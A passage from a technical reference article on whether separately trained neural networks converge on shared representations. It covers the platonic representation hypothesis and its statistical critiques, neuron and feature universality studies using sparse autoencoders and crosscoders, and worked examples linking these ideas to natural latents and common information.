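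The capacity hypothesis is that larger networks are more likely to converge on the same representation. If there is a single best representation, two small networks may be unable to express it and may learn different approximations, whereas two large networks can both get close to it. This argument depends on the substantial assumption that different training objectives have roughly the same optimum.

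Greater capacity alone could also make networks less alike, because a larger network has more ways to fit the same data. Huh and colleagues therefore need the simplicity bias hypothesis. Deep networks tend to find simple solutions even when the training objective doesn't explicitly reward simplicity, and Huh and colleagues propose that this tendency strengthens with size. Large networks would then converge on a small set of simple solutions.

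Ramidi and Scharp (2026) point out in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, a mainly philosophical paper, that all three hypotheses explain why similarity might increase, but not why models of images and models of text should have any structure in common. Huh and colleagues rely on their mathematical argument to explain the shared structure.

### An idealised world where convergence is exact

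The argument assumes that the world is a sequence of discrete events, z₁ to z_T. An observation function maps each event to something measurable, such as an image or a word. The function is deterministic and one-to-one, so it never maps two different events to the same output.

Now consider a contrastive learner, a system that learns by telling pairs that belong together from random pairs. It receives two observations, a and b. In a positive pair, a and b occurred close together in time. In a negative pair, the learner's trainer drew them independently. Let p be the share of positive pairs, P(a) and P(b) the frequencies of the two observations, and P_co(a, b) the probability of drawing them as a positive pair. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the pair is positive are:

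[p × P_co(a, b)] / [(1 − p) × P(a) × P(b)]

The logarithm of these odds is the sum of two terms:

log [P_co(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + log [p / (1 − p)]

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, which measures how much more often they occur together than they would by chance. For example, if 10% of observations are of a dog and 5% are of a lead, independent draws would produce the pair (dog, lead) 0.5% of the time. If 2% of positive pairs are (dog, lead), the two occur together four times as often as they would by chance, and their PMI is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The second term is the same for every pair.

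The learner's estimate of the log odds is the inner product of its representations of a and b. If training finds the best possible answer, then:

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = PMI(a, b) + constant

So the learner's kernel is a table of PMI values, shifted by a constant. The shift does not affect which items have the largest inner products with a given item. Not every table of numbers can be a table of inner products, so Huh and colleagues prove that a representation with these inner products exists if the world is smooth enough, which roughly means that each event tends to recur near itself and the PMI values of different events do not vary too much. They concede that this condition is "somewhat strict".

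The last step brings in the second modality. Because observations are one-to-one, two images occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the two corresponding words. The PMI of the images, the words and the events is therefore the same:

⟨f_img(x_a), f_img(x_b)⟩ − c_img = PMI(z_a, z_b) = ⟨f_text(y_a), f_text(y_b)⟩ − c_text

A learner that sees only images and one that sees only words end up with the same kernel, apart from the constants. In this idealised world, the "shared statistical model of reality" is the table of which events tend to occur together.

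Huh and colleagues tested the idea on colours. They counted which colours appeared within four pixels of each other in a collection of small photographs, calculated the PMI of each pair, and arranged the colours so that pairs with high PMI were close together. They made similar arrangements from two language models' representations of 20 colour words. All of these roughly matched a standard map of how people perceive colour. The result is encouraging for the mechanism because the pixel counts involve no language and the language models had never seen an image. However, the test covers only 20 colour words, and people can both see and name colours unusually directly.

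### The limits that Huh and colleagues acknowledge

Real observations do not correspond one-to-one. For example, "a dog on a lead" describes thousands of different photographs. Huh and colleagues ask whether language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and how an image could express "I believe in the freedom of speech". Two models can't converge completely if their inputs contain different information. Huh and colleagues suggest a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which similarity is limited by how much information the inputs share and by the models' capacity.

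This version predicts that more informative captions will raise the score. To test it, Huh and colleagues had a language model summarise long image descriptions at several lengths. Longer captions gave higher scores.

The derivation also covers only contrastive learners, whereas the language models in the main experiment learned by predicting the next word. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that predictive models also learn co-occurrence statistics, but the exact result doesn't apply to these models.

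"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" raises some doubts about the scope of the hypothesis. Robotics has no standard way of representing the state of the world, and a system built for one narrow purpose may do better with shortcuts that have little to do with reality. Networks might also become alike because their makers have similar aims and equipment. Researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and they favour designs that run well on existing hardware.

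### How much similarity arises by chance?

In the most detailed statistical challenge, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that measures such as CKA give high scores to unrelated representations if the models are wide enough, meaning that each representation has many numbers. For example, among 1,000 random arrows in a space of 100,000 dimensions, almost all pairs are nearly at right angles, so the table of their similarities has large values on the diagonal and values close to zero everywhere else. A second, unrelated set of random arrows produces nearly the same table, so a measure that compares whole tables gives the two sets a high score. Since better models tend to be wider, their CKA scores can rise for this reason alone.

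The neighbour score doesn't have this problem. Gröger and colleagues prove that its expected value for unrelated representations is k/(n − 1), however wide the models are.

Their correction works for any measure. They shuffle the captions so that each image has the wrong one, recalculate the score for every pair of layers, and take the maximum as in the original analysis. They repeat this a few hundred times and find a threshold, τ, that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ. With a threshold of 0.013, a neighbour score of 0.16 would become about 0.15.

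Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same Wikipedia images as Huh and colleagues. They then calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the capability of the language model:

| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA, version already adjusted for small samples | 0.65 | −0.01 |
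| Neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in the neighbour score barely changes. The increase in CKA with capability mostly disappears, though a correlation of 0.45 remains. The representations are still similar, since all 204 pairs scored above chance on both kinds of measure.

A further test compared distances within small neighbourhoods. After correction, the models agreed on which items were nearest but showed no significant agreement on exactly how close those items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items are near each other. They present it as a refinement of the platonic hypothesis, since agreement on all distances implies agreement on neighbours but not the reverse.

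Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, doubt that random arrows explain the width effect in real networks, whose representations are far from random. The correction doesn't depend on that explanation, because it shuffles real representations. They also suggest why models would agree on an object's neighbours but not on distances. In their model, each object has a small set of attributes, and its representation is a weighted sum of one direction per attribute, plus noise. A terrier might have the attributes "dog", "small" and "furry". All strong models place it near objects that share many of these attributes, but one model may give more weight to size and another to fur, so the distances differ.

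Some of their evidence supports this account. The sparse attribute-like features they extracted from the representations often agreed across modalities better than the original representations did. Language models and text-embedding models also agreed more about common words than about rare ones, as expected if the noise came from a shortage of training examples.

Other work from 2026 suggests that "local" and "global" may be the wrong way to describe what survives. Unlike the neighbour score, CKA covers the whole table and takes account of distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates these two differences by testing relations and distances at both local and global scales. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) summarises the recent findings as convergence in relations at both scales, with weaker convergence when distances must also agree.

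*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that within the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the size trend from 0.68 to −0.85, and that features of the individual models predicted the drop. A corrected trend may therefore partly reflect properties of individual models, not only what the models share.

### Coarse agreement and fine disagreement

Even if the neighbour score remains above chance after correction, it may be weak evidence that two models agree on fine detail. In a set of 1,024 varied Wikipedia images, a car's ten nearest neighbours may be the only other vehicles. A vision model and a language model will then both select them because the set contains no closer matches.

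In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by enlarging the collection from which the models could draw neighbours. With more cars available, the vision model's nearest neighbours might be cars photographed from the same angle, while the language model's might be captions about the same make of car. Both choices are reasonable, but they don't overlap. With k fixed at 10, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Scores for pairs of models of the same modality remained stable as the collection grew.

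When Koepke and colleagues instead let the neighbourhood grow with the collection, setting k to 1% of the items, the score stayed about the same at every size. The original experiment used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it had measured agreement at this coarse level. Koepke and colleagues argue that the "local" similarity that survived the correction in Gröger and colleagues' work is coarse too, because a neighbourhood of ten is not very local in a collection of a thousand.

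A score of 0.008 is still far above chance, since random lists of ten items from 15 million would almost never overlap. Koepke and colleagues accept this but reply that two identical representations would agree at every level of detail. I think the disagreement is over which standard to apply, not over the numbers. A score above chance shows that the models share structure, but not that they have converged on one representation.

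They also found that the trend with capability levels off for newer language models, and that scores fall when each image can have several captions. They conclude that models of different modalities agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. Agreement on broad categories isn't enough to conclude that the choice of modality makes no difference, though supporters of text-only training have cited the hypothesis as a reason to think so.

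In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues partly answer the claim that the trend has stopped. They compared 21 language models with a recent vision model, and rated the language models on MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. With the Wikipedia captions, MMLU results correlated with the neighbour score at 0.46. With detailed captions written by people, the correlation rose to 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after they cut those captions to a tenth of their length. The quality of the captions therefore seems to matter more than their length. Scores on mathematical word problems did not correlate significantly with similarity, contrary to what Huh and colleagues had found with older models. The collections in this study also had 1,024 items, so it doesn't address the disagreement about detail.

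*Vision-Language Models Fail to Generalize Across Modalities* (ICLR 2026) makes a more sweeping claim. It reports that no linear map can align the vision and language representations inside certain combined models, and argues that scale will not help because each modality contains different information. It concludes that the results "falsify a strong version" of the hypothesis. That version is stronger than the one Huh and colleagues defend, since they had already accepted that differences in information between modalities limit convergence.

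The evidence in late 2026 supports a narrower claim than the original paper's. The broad neighbourhoods in separately trained vision and language models match well beyond chance, and the match is closer for better language models, at least when the captions are good. There is little evidence that the two kinds of model are converging on the same distances, and the largest tests count against convergence on fine detail.

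### Does similarity show what a network represents?

Even if two models agreed perfectly, it would remain an open philosophical question what their internal states are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that a similarity score can't answer it, drawing on a puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in someone's brain becomes active whenever they see a dog, or a horse in poor light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and that the horse causes an error. But if a state represents whatever activates it, this one represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and no error has occurred. The state also correlates with the pattern of light that dogs reflect, so correlation can't settle whether it represents the animal or the light.

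One well-known response is that content depends on function. On this view, a state represents dogs if its function is to help the system deal with dogs, and its activation by a horse is a failure to perform that function. For a neural network, the relevant function could come from training. Landau and Keren conclude that researchers need to study how later parts of a network use a representation in particular tasks, which a table of similarities does not record, and they recommend interpretability research for this.

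Landau and Keren treat Gröger and colleagues' results as a practical illustration of their concern, but the two problems are different. Shuffling captions can remove chance agreement, whereas no statistical correction can determine whether a state is about dogs or about light. Landau and Keren also acknowledge a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which models converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their data. Their objection applies mainly to the further inference from convergence to a single underlying reality.

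Ramidi and Scharp accept that models share structure, but they reject that step. Their best example is the dragon. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" occupy similar positions in models of the two languages, near the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons resemble pictures of serpents. Dragons don't exist, so this shared structure can't come from them. In another example, someone warms one hand, cools the other, and puts both into the same water, which feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one. Models may therefore share a concept of "hot" that partly describes people and not just the water.

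These examples are effective against the view that networks uncover the fundamental structure of reality, which is how Ramidi and Scharp read the hypothesis. They are weaker against the hypothesis's mathematical formulation, because Huh and colleagues allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, "with no further physical meaning". People write about and draw dragons in consistent ways, and those habits are part of the process that generates the data. On this reading, a model of dragons is accurate about human culture, but much of what the comparison with Plato's cave suggests is lost.

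*Reality and Practice*, an ICML 2026 paper, accepts the evidence of convergence and the use of kernels, but argues that the mathematics describes only relations between items and that the platonic interpretation is added to it. The paper offers an alternative drawn from Wittgenstein's later philosophy, in which categories are useful ways of compressing experience, what people do with images and language connects the two, and the geometry that models share is a snapshot of practices that continue to change.

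It is hard to decide between these interpretations using the existing experiments, because people produced nearly all of the data. They choose what to photograph and what to write about, and many of those choices overlap. We would expect a model trained on photographs and a model trained on sentences to agree if both had learned the structure of the world, but also if both had learned what people find worth recording. Ramidi and Scharp therefore consider the possibility that the shared structure depends on human brains or on the environments in which people live.

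## Universality of features and circuits

Universality is the claim that particular features, such as curve detectors, form in different networks and, for circuits, that similar weights connect them. Showing that two networks arrange a set of inputs identically doesn't establish this, because they can do so without sharing a single neuron, like the two networks whose arrangements of terrier, wolf and bear differed by a quarter turn.

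Whether universality holds matters to researchers who analyse networks by hand. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, point out that if every network has completely different circuits, it makes little sense to put a lot of manual effort into the details of one, and automated methods would be a better choice. If universality largely holds, researchers can use a circuit worked out in one network as a reference for the next.

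### Pairing neurons one by one

Li and colleagues produced some of the earliest figures when they paired neurons from separately trained networks by correlation. In the first layer, 17% of neurons had no counterpart with a correlation above 0.5. The share rose to 37% in the second layer, 63% in the third and 92% in the fourth, then fell to 75% in the fifth.

Some neurons may lack a counterpart because the networks divide the same work differently. If one network uses six neurons for faces and the other uses five, one-to-one matching pairs one face neuron with an unrelated neuron. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of neurons in the other network, with a penalty that pushed most of the weights to zero. On average, a prediction needed 4.7 neurons in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. In the three layers above, the predictions were poor even without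 the penalty, and they could not tell whether the networks really differed there or the fitting procedure had failed.

In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." This was the last of three claims they labelled speculative and compared to those of Theodor Schwann, an early cell theorist. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but his third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong.

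Olah and colleagues' evidence consisted of two kinds of low-level feature, curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors. The latter respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which seems to help a network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. They showed both kinds in four image-recognition networks of different designs, and found such features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. They suspected that universality was true, but didn't know whether these features were typical.

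### Rosetta neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023) describes a search across eight vision models whose training differed much more. Five analyse images and learned from category labels, captions or images alone. The other three generate images.

The researchers used a generator to produce 1,600 pictures and ran each analysing model on them. They then correlated the activations of every unit in the generator with those of every unit in the analysing model, position by position across each picture. They kept a pair only if each unit was among the other's five best matches. To find concepts common to several analysing models, they looked for generator units that had a partner in all of them. After they merged duplicates, about 50 concepts typically remained. In pictures of tench, a kind of fish, these included the fish, the head and hand of the person holding it,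 and things that are harder to name, such as shading.

The researchers also used matched units to edit pictures. In one case, they started with a picture of a glass of beer, lowered a unit's activation, and searched for a picture consistent with the change. The result showed the same glass without the beer. This links the unit to the concept more convincingly than a correlation does.

The researchers acknowledge that correlations can be misleading. In one picture of a dog with no visible tongue, matched units in two models both fired where the tongue would normally be. They treat this as a possible spurious correlation. But two units that make the same mistake may well be the same feature, and "tongue" may be the wrong name for it.

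### What share of neurons is universal?

Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of a network is universal in five GPT-2 language models that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. They chose these favourable conditions to get a rough upper limit on the similarity to expect between models that differ more.

They ran the models on 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and found each neuron's best match in each of the other four models. For comparison, they made random mixtures of the neurons in each layer. The mixtures keep essentially all the information in the layer, but no longer correspond to individual neurons. For each neuron they calculated:

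excess correlation = average over the other four models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixture)

In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family. These percentages depend partly on the choice of 0.5, and Gurnee and colleagues say no threshold is principled.

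The neurons that passed were also unusual in that they fired rarely but strongly, and most had a clear interpretation. One responds when the previous token contains a comma, and another to medical text. Gurnee and colleagues also studied how neurons affect the rest of the network, and found some that switch off attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, found that the share of universal neurons falls as models grow. They compared language models from four families, with roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, and counted pairs of neurons that were each other's best match. The number of pairs grew as the number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. The models had between 40,000 and 2 million neurons. With an exponent of 0.6,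 the number of matched neurons would grow about tenfold over that fiftyfold range, and their share of all neurons would fall to about a fifth of what it was. Vision models with up to 5 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

Untrained networks produced few matches and no consistent trend with size. The trend also disappeared in trained networks when the experimenters misaligned the inputs, so that the activations they compared no longer came from corresponding parts of the data.

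Dravid and colleagues attribute the trend to superposition, in which a network spreads a feature over neurons that also serve other purposes. Olah and colleagues had seen this in InceptionV1. One layer has a dedicated car detector, but the next spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. Another network could have the same car feature but mix it with bird features, so a search for matching neurons would miss the shared feature.

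In the mathematical version of this explanation, the feature ranked r has importance proportional to r^(−β), with β greater than 1. A network of N neurons has limited capacity for keeping features separate. As N grows, the network isolates more features, but it also uses part of the added capacity to make the most important ones cleaner. The number of features clean enough to match therefore grows only as N^(1/β). An exponent between 0.5 and 0.7 corresponds to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

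Under the model, matched neurons should become more selective in larger networks, and Dravid and colleagues found that they do. In one case study, they used a single matched neuron to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages. It scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while an unmatched neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09. This is only one example, but it shows that a matched neuron can closely track a real category.

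### Features spread across neurons

If superposition hides shared features, researchers need to separate the features before they compare them. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a larger one. Its encoder turns a vector of activations, x, into a much longer list of numbers, s, of which nearly all are zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions, one for each non-zero number. In a common version the encoder keeps only the k largest numbers:

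s = TopK(encoder(x)), x̂ = decoder(s)

Training makes the reconstruction x̂ as close to x as possible. The list of directions is the SAE's dictionary, and each direction is a candidate feature. The car feature, for example, could have its own entry even if no neuron responded only to cars.

An SAE's dictionary depends partly on how the SAE was trained. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders: Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility* (2026) cites two earlier papers, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* and *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. The last title recalls the 2015 finding by Li and colleagues that groups of neurons covered the same regions but the individual neurons differed. If two SAEs of the same model can differ, a mismatch between the SAEs of two models doesn't show that the models themselves have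 different features.

One solution is to train a single SAE for several models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) used an adapter for each of four language models to map its activations into a shared space, then trained one SAE with 32,768 features on the mapped activations, without labels showing which model each came from. For each pair of models, the paper took each model's 32 most active features on the same input and divided the number in both sets by the number in either. This ratio was between 0.591 and 0.614, so about 24 of the 32 features were the same. For pairs that included OLMo, a model absent from the SAE's training, it was between 0.602 and 0.613.

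Two random sets of 32 features would almost never overlap, so an overlap of 24 is large. However, some features may be active on nearly any text, and these would count as shared even if the models were processing different passages. Comparing mismatched passages would show how much these features contribute to the overlap. The adapters may also create some of the agreement, since they are designed to put different models into a common format. The result shows that one dictionary can describe several models, but it isn't an estimate of how many features the models would share if each had its own SAE.

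A crosscoder also learns one dictionary for several models, but without first mapping their activations into a shared space. Each model has its own encoder and decoder. The crosscoder adds the encoders' outputs into one list of feature activations, and each decoder rebuilds its model's activations from that list. Because the models share the list, feature 500 is the same feature in every model by construction.

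Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, tested each encoder on its own. An encoder generally could not produce a list from which the other model's activations could be rebuilt, and the separate encoders did not produce matching lists for the same input. A crosscoder can thus describe two models with one set of features even though neither model's activations alone are enough to recover that set.

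Dhimoila and colleagues distinguish two properties that researchers often treat as one. Translation means that one model's activations can be mapped to another's through their SAE dictionaries, and concept consistency means that the dictionary entries match one to one. The two properties are mathematically equivalent if the SAEs reconstruct activations perfectly and no two lists of feature activations decode to the same vector. The second condition can fail because an SAE has more features than the activations have dimensions. In the experiments, training for one property did not reliably produce the other.

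They also checked their measure of alignment against human judgement. Participants saw the images that most strongly activated one feature, then chose which of two other sets came from its supposed counterpart. The odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times as high for features with good alignment scores as for features from SAEs trained without alignment. When the researchers tried to align real data without specifying which inputs corresponded, they could not match individual inputs, but pairing as little as 1% of the data was enough.

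### How a matching method creates or misses matches

Even with two fixed dictionaries, the share of features that match depends on the rule for counting. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares SAEs before and after the removal of some of a language model's weights, defines three rules. Here is an invented case with three features in each dictionary:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
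| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Suppose a match requires a similarity of at least 0.7, the main threshold in the paper.

- The one-way rule counts every A feature whose best match passes the threshold. All three have B1 as their best match and pass, so the match rate is 100%.
- The mutual rule also requires the A feature to be the best match for its partner. B1's best match is A1, so only A1 counts, and the rate is 33%.
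- The greedy rule pairs off the most similar features first and uses each feature once. It accepts A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, but A3 is left with B3 at 0.40, so the rate is 67%.

At a threshold of 0.9, all three rules give 33%. The paper reports results at five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9 and uses the mutual rule as its main rule because it is the most conservative.

But without a threshold, the mutual rule can find matches in pure noise. Suppose two networks have n neurons each, and every similarity between them is an independent random number. Each entry in the table of similarities has a 1 in 2n − 1 chance of being the largest in both its row and its column. With n² entries, we would expect about n/2 mutual best matches, so about half the neurons would appear to have a counterpart. Similarities between real networks aren't independent random numbers, and the untrained networks that Dravid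 and colleagues tested produced far fewer matches. Still, a count of mutual matches means little without a control such as untrained networks.

Controls can also hide shared features. Gurnee and colleagues subtract the best correlation with a random mixture, so a neuron with a correlation of 0.8 fails if a mixture reaches 0.4. This is reasonable for testing whether individual neurons are special, but it doesn't count features that both networks spread across many neurons. Li and colleagues applied their threshold of 0.5 to the correlation itself, so their finding that 83% of first-layer neurons had a match and Gurnee and colleagues' figure of about 1% measure different things, even apart from the differences between a vision network and a language model.

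### Strong and weak universality

Researchers can avoid the matching problem by studying small networks trained on mathematical tasks, for which they can list the possible features beforehand. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) used such tasks to distinguish two versions of the hypothesis. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits arise in all networks trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, networks share underlying principles, but each implements them in somewhat arbitrary features and circuits.

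One of their tasks is addition on a clock with 113 hours. The network receives two numbers, a and b, and has to give the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. Earlier work had shown that networks solve this by treating numbers as rotations. Each number a becomes a rotation by k × a/113 of a full turn, where k is a whole number that the network settles on during training. Rotating by the angle for a and then by the angle for b is the same as rotating by the angle for a + b. The network then gives each possible answer c a score:

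score(c) = 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

The score is highest when c is the right answer. Any k from 1 to 56 works, and a network can use several and add their scores.

Chughtai and colleagues generalised this to any finite group, a set whose elements combine according to fixed rules. Instead of rotations, the network uses some other family of matrices whose products follow the group's rules. (Mathematicians call such a family a representation, which is unrelated to a network's representation of an input.) Each group has a known list of basic families, and these are the possible features.

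They studied the group of 120 ways to reorder five objects in most detail. The network receives two reorderings and has to predict the result of doing one after the other. In the main network, 7 neurons used a family of 1 × 1 matrices, 119 used a family of 4 × 4 matrices, and 2 never fired. To check that the network depended on these matrices, they deleted the 4 × 4 products from the neurons' activations, and the network's error rose from almost zero to above the level of random guessing.

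They then trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Most often, a network learned two families, typically the same two as the main network. But some learned different families, some learned more than two, and none learned the family of 6 × 6 matrices. Across seven groups and two network designs, every network they examined used the same general method, but the families varied. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports weak universality and counts against strong universality.

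Their results on reordering are more informative than those on the 113-hour clock. Since 113 is prime, multiplying every number by a suitable constant turns any k into any other without changing the rule for addition. Nothing in the task therefore favors one k over another, so strong universality can't hold. The matrix families for reordering differ in size and in how easy they are to learn. These differences could have led all the networks to the same choice, but they didn't always do so.

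It is less clear which version holds for networks that do practical tasks. The curve detectors and the GPT-2 neurons that switch off attention heads are consistent with strong universality for some simple circuits. Gurnee and colleagues also mention that other researchers had found induction heads across language models. These are attention heads that help a model continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. For individual neurons, strong universality looks false, since only a few per cent match even between models that differ only in their starting weights. Researchers using SAEs might still find that most features match, but the circuits could still differ, because two networks can compute the same feature in different ways.

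Weak universality fits all of these results, partly because it is hard to refute. In the group tasks, a network using a method outside the known list would have been a counterexample. Language and vision have no such list, so if a feature appears in one network but not in another, a supporter of weak universality can always say that the two networks learned different solutions from the same set.

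## Where the three hypotheses agree and where they differ

All three hypotheses predict that separately trained systems end up with something in common, but the something is different in each case.

| | Natural abstraction hypothesis | Universality | Platonic representation hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What converges | Latents that summarise what matters far away | Features, and the circuits that compute them | The table of similarities between inputs |
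| When two systems count as the same | Each system's latent is a function of the other's | The same inputs activate both features and, for circuits, similar weights connect them | In the mathematics, the tables match up to a constant; in the experiments, items have the same nearest neighbours |
| What drives convergence | The structure of the physical world, plus pressure on learners to be compact and robust | Not settled; similar training may leave few good solutions | More tasks, larger networks and a bias towards simple solutions |
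| Are humans included? | Yes, human concepts are part of the claim | Not in the claim itself | Not in the main claim, though Huh and colleagues cite similarities between networks and brains |
| What would count against it | Capable agents in the same environment whose concepts don't translate | For the strong version, networks trained alike that learn different features; the weak version is hard to refute | Similarity that stops growing with capability even when the inputs carry the same information |

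The platonic hypothesis uses one standard of sameness in its mathematics and another in its measurements. *From Plato to Aristotle* arranges the possible standards in a lattice, a partial ordering from lenient to strict. Convergence on a single representation is at the top, while neighbour overlap, the main evidence for it, is near the bottom. The paper also defends the possibility of convergence under stricter standards than neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues had found that their correction removes most of the growth in CKA, but correcting a maximum over many layers can produce this result, so the paper treats convergence on whole tables as an open question.

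*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can assess the platonic hypothesis until its supporters specify what they are comparing and which differences they ignore. If they ignore too many differences, convergence is nearly trivial. If they require exact agreement on distances, models with different widths and objectives will generally fail to meet that standard. The same applies to the other two hypotheses. Requiring only that one representation be a function of another is very lenient, while requiring individual neurons to match is strict, so the same pair of models can easily pass one test and fail the other.

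Ramidi and Scharp also object that the platonic hypothesis's target, a probability distribution over events, is not a representation or something a representation could become. This objection seems answerable, since the distribution determines a table of similarities and a representation can come to have that table.

The next three examples are this reference's own reasoning, though the second uses a pair of bits that is standard in information theory.

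### The idealised world has a natural latent

In Huh and colleagues' idealised world, every event has exactly one image and one description. Suppose a dog or a cat wears a red or a blue collar, and the four possible events are equally likely. Knowing which event occurred gives 2 bits of information.

Let X₁ be the image and X₂ the description. Each determines the event, so H(event | X₁) = H(event | X₂) = 0 and redundancy holds exactly. Once the event is known, no uncertainty remains about the image or the description. The two are therefore independent given the event, so mediation also holds exactly and the event is an exact natural latent over image and text.

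Now suppose the captions never mention the collar. A caption then leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the event, so redundancy fails for the collar. The image and the caption each still reveal the animal, and the animal determines the caption, so "dog or cat" is an exact natural latent that carries 1 bit. This matches Huh and colleagues' weaker version of their hypothesis, in which the mutual information between the inputs (here also 1 bit) limits how similar the representations can become.

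Real captions are messier, because people mention a collar only in some of them. If they mention it at random half the time, there is no exact natural latent. The animal is still the most that one can always recover from both the image and the caption, but even given the animal, the two share an average of half a bit of information about the collar. Using the whole event as the latent accounts for everything they share, but the caption then leaves half a bit of uncertainty about the latent.

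### The same kernel with no natural latent

Suppose half of all days are wet, the other half are dry, and successive days match 90% of the time. A contrastive learner sees two days and has to classify them as successive or independently drawn. Two thirds of its training pairs are successive.

Successive days are both wet 45% of the time, compared with 25% for independent draws. For two wet days, the odds that they are successive are (2/3 × 0.45) / (1/3 × 0.25) = 3.6. The odds are the same for two dry days, but only 0.4 for a mismatched pair. The ideal kernel contains the logarithms of these odds:

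K(wet, wet) = K(dry, dry) = log₂ 3.6 ≈ 1.85

K(wet, dry) = log₂ 0.4 ≈ −1.32

One learner might see the weather in photographs and another might read about it in a diary. If there is exactly one photograph and one diary entry for each kind of weather, both learners arrive at this table.

But today's weather and tomorrow's have no exact natural latent. The latent would have to be a function of each day's weather alone. Since a wet day can come before either a wet day or a dry one, the function has to give the same answer for "wet tomorrow" and "dry tomorrow". It is therefore a constant, which leaves the two days correlated. Taking today's weather as the latent does explain the correlation, but someone who sees only tomorrow's weather remains uncertain about it:

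H(X₁ | X₂) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

The whole latent is worth only 1 bit, so this is a large error.

The learners agree because they have estimated the same co-occurrence statistics, whether or not a hidden quantity explains them. The photograph and the diary entry for a single day do have an exact natural latent, that day's weather. So the platonic derivation supplies natural latents between modalities, but it doesn't show that the events themselves have any. Wentworth's examples, such as the temperature shared by two chunks of gas, mostly concern relations between different parts of the world.

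### A shared latent with a low neighbour score

Two models process the same 1,024 items, half of which have some property. Both models separate the halves perfectly and by a wide gap, but each places the items within a half at random, independently of the other model.

A process assigns each item a position in both models. We can tell from either position whether the item has the property, and given whether it does, the two positions are independent. The property is therefore an exact natural latent over the two representations.

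The mutual nearest-neighbour score barely rises when two models share only this division into halves. With k = 10, an item's ten neighbours in each model all come from the 511 other items in its half. Each neighbour in one list has a 10 in 511 chance of appearing in the other, so the expected score is about 0.02, compared with 0.01 for unrelated models. If k were 511, the score would be 1, because both lists would contain every other item in the half. CKA would also be high if the gap between the halves were large compared with the spread within them.

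A search for matching neurons could miss the property too, if one of the models spread it over many neurons.

Evidence for one hypothesis therefore only partly supports the others. A high neighbour score shows that two models share some structure, but that structure needn't consist of natural latents, and models with a low score may still share an important latent. When two networks have a matching feature, its value can be recovered from either network, which is evidence of redundancy but not of mediation. Wentworth and Lorell cite Huh and colleagues' results, along with the success of merging networks and the interpretable structure inside them, as evidence that convergence of concepts is "the default outcome to at least a large extent". The neighbour scores make that more plausible, but they don't test whether the shared structure satisfies the redundancy and mediation conditions.

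### What two variables have in common

Information theorists worked on a very similar problem in the 1970s. The mutual information I(X₁; X₂) measures how many bits two variables share, but there may be no third variable that consists of exactly those bits. Two definitions of "common information" are attempts to identify such a variable.

Gács and Körner (1973) looked for the most informative variable that one can compute with certainty from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. This variable is exactly redundant across X₁ and X₂, and its entropy is called their Gács–Körner common information.

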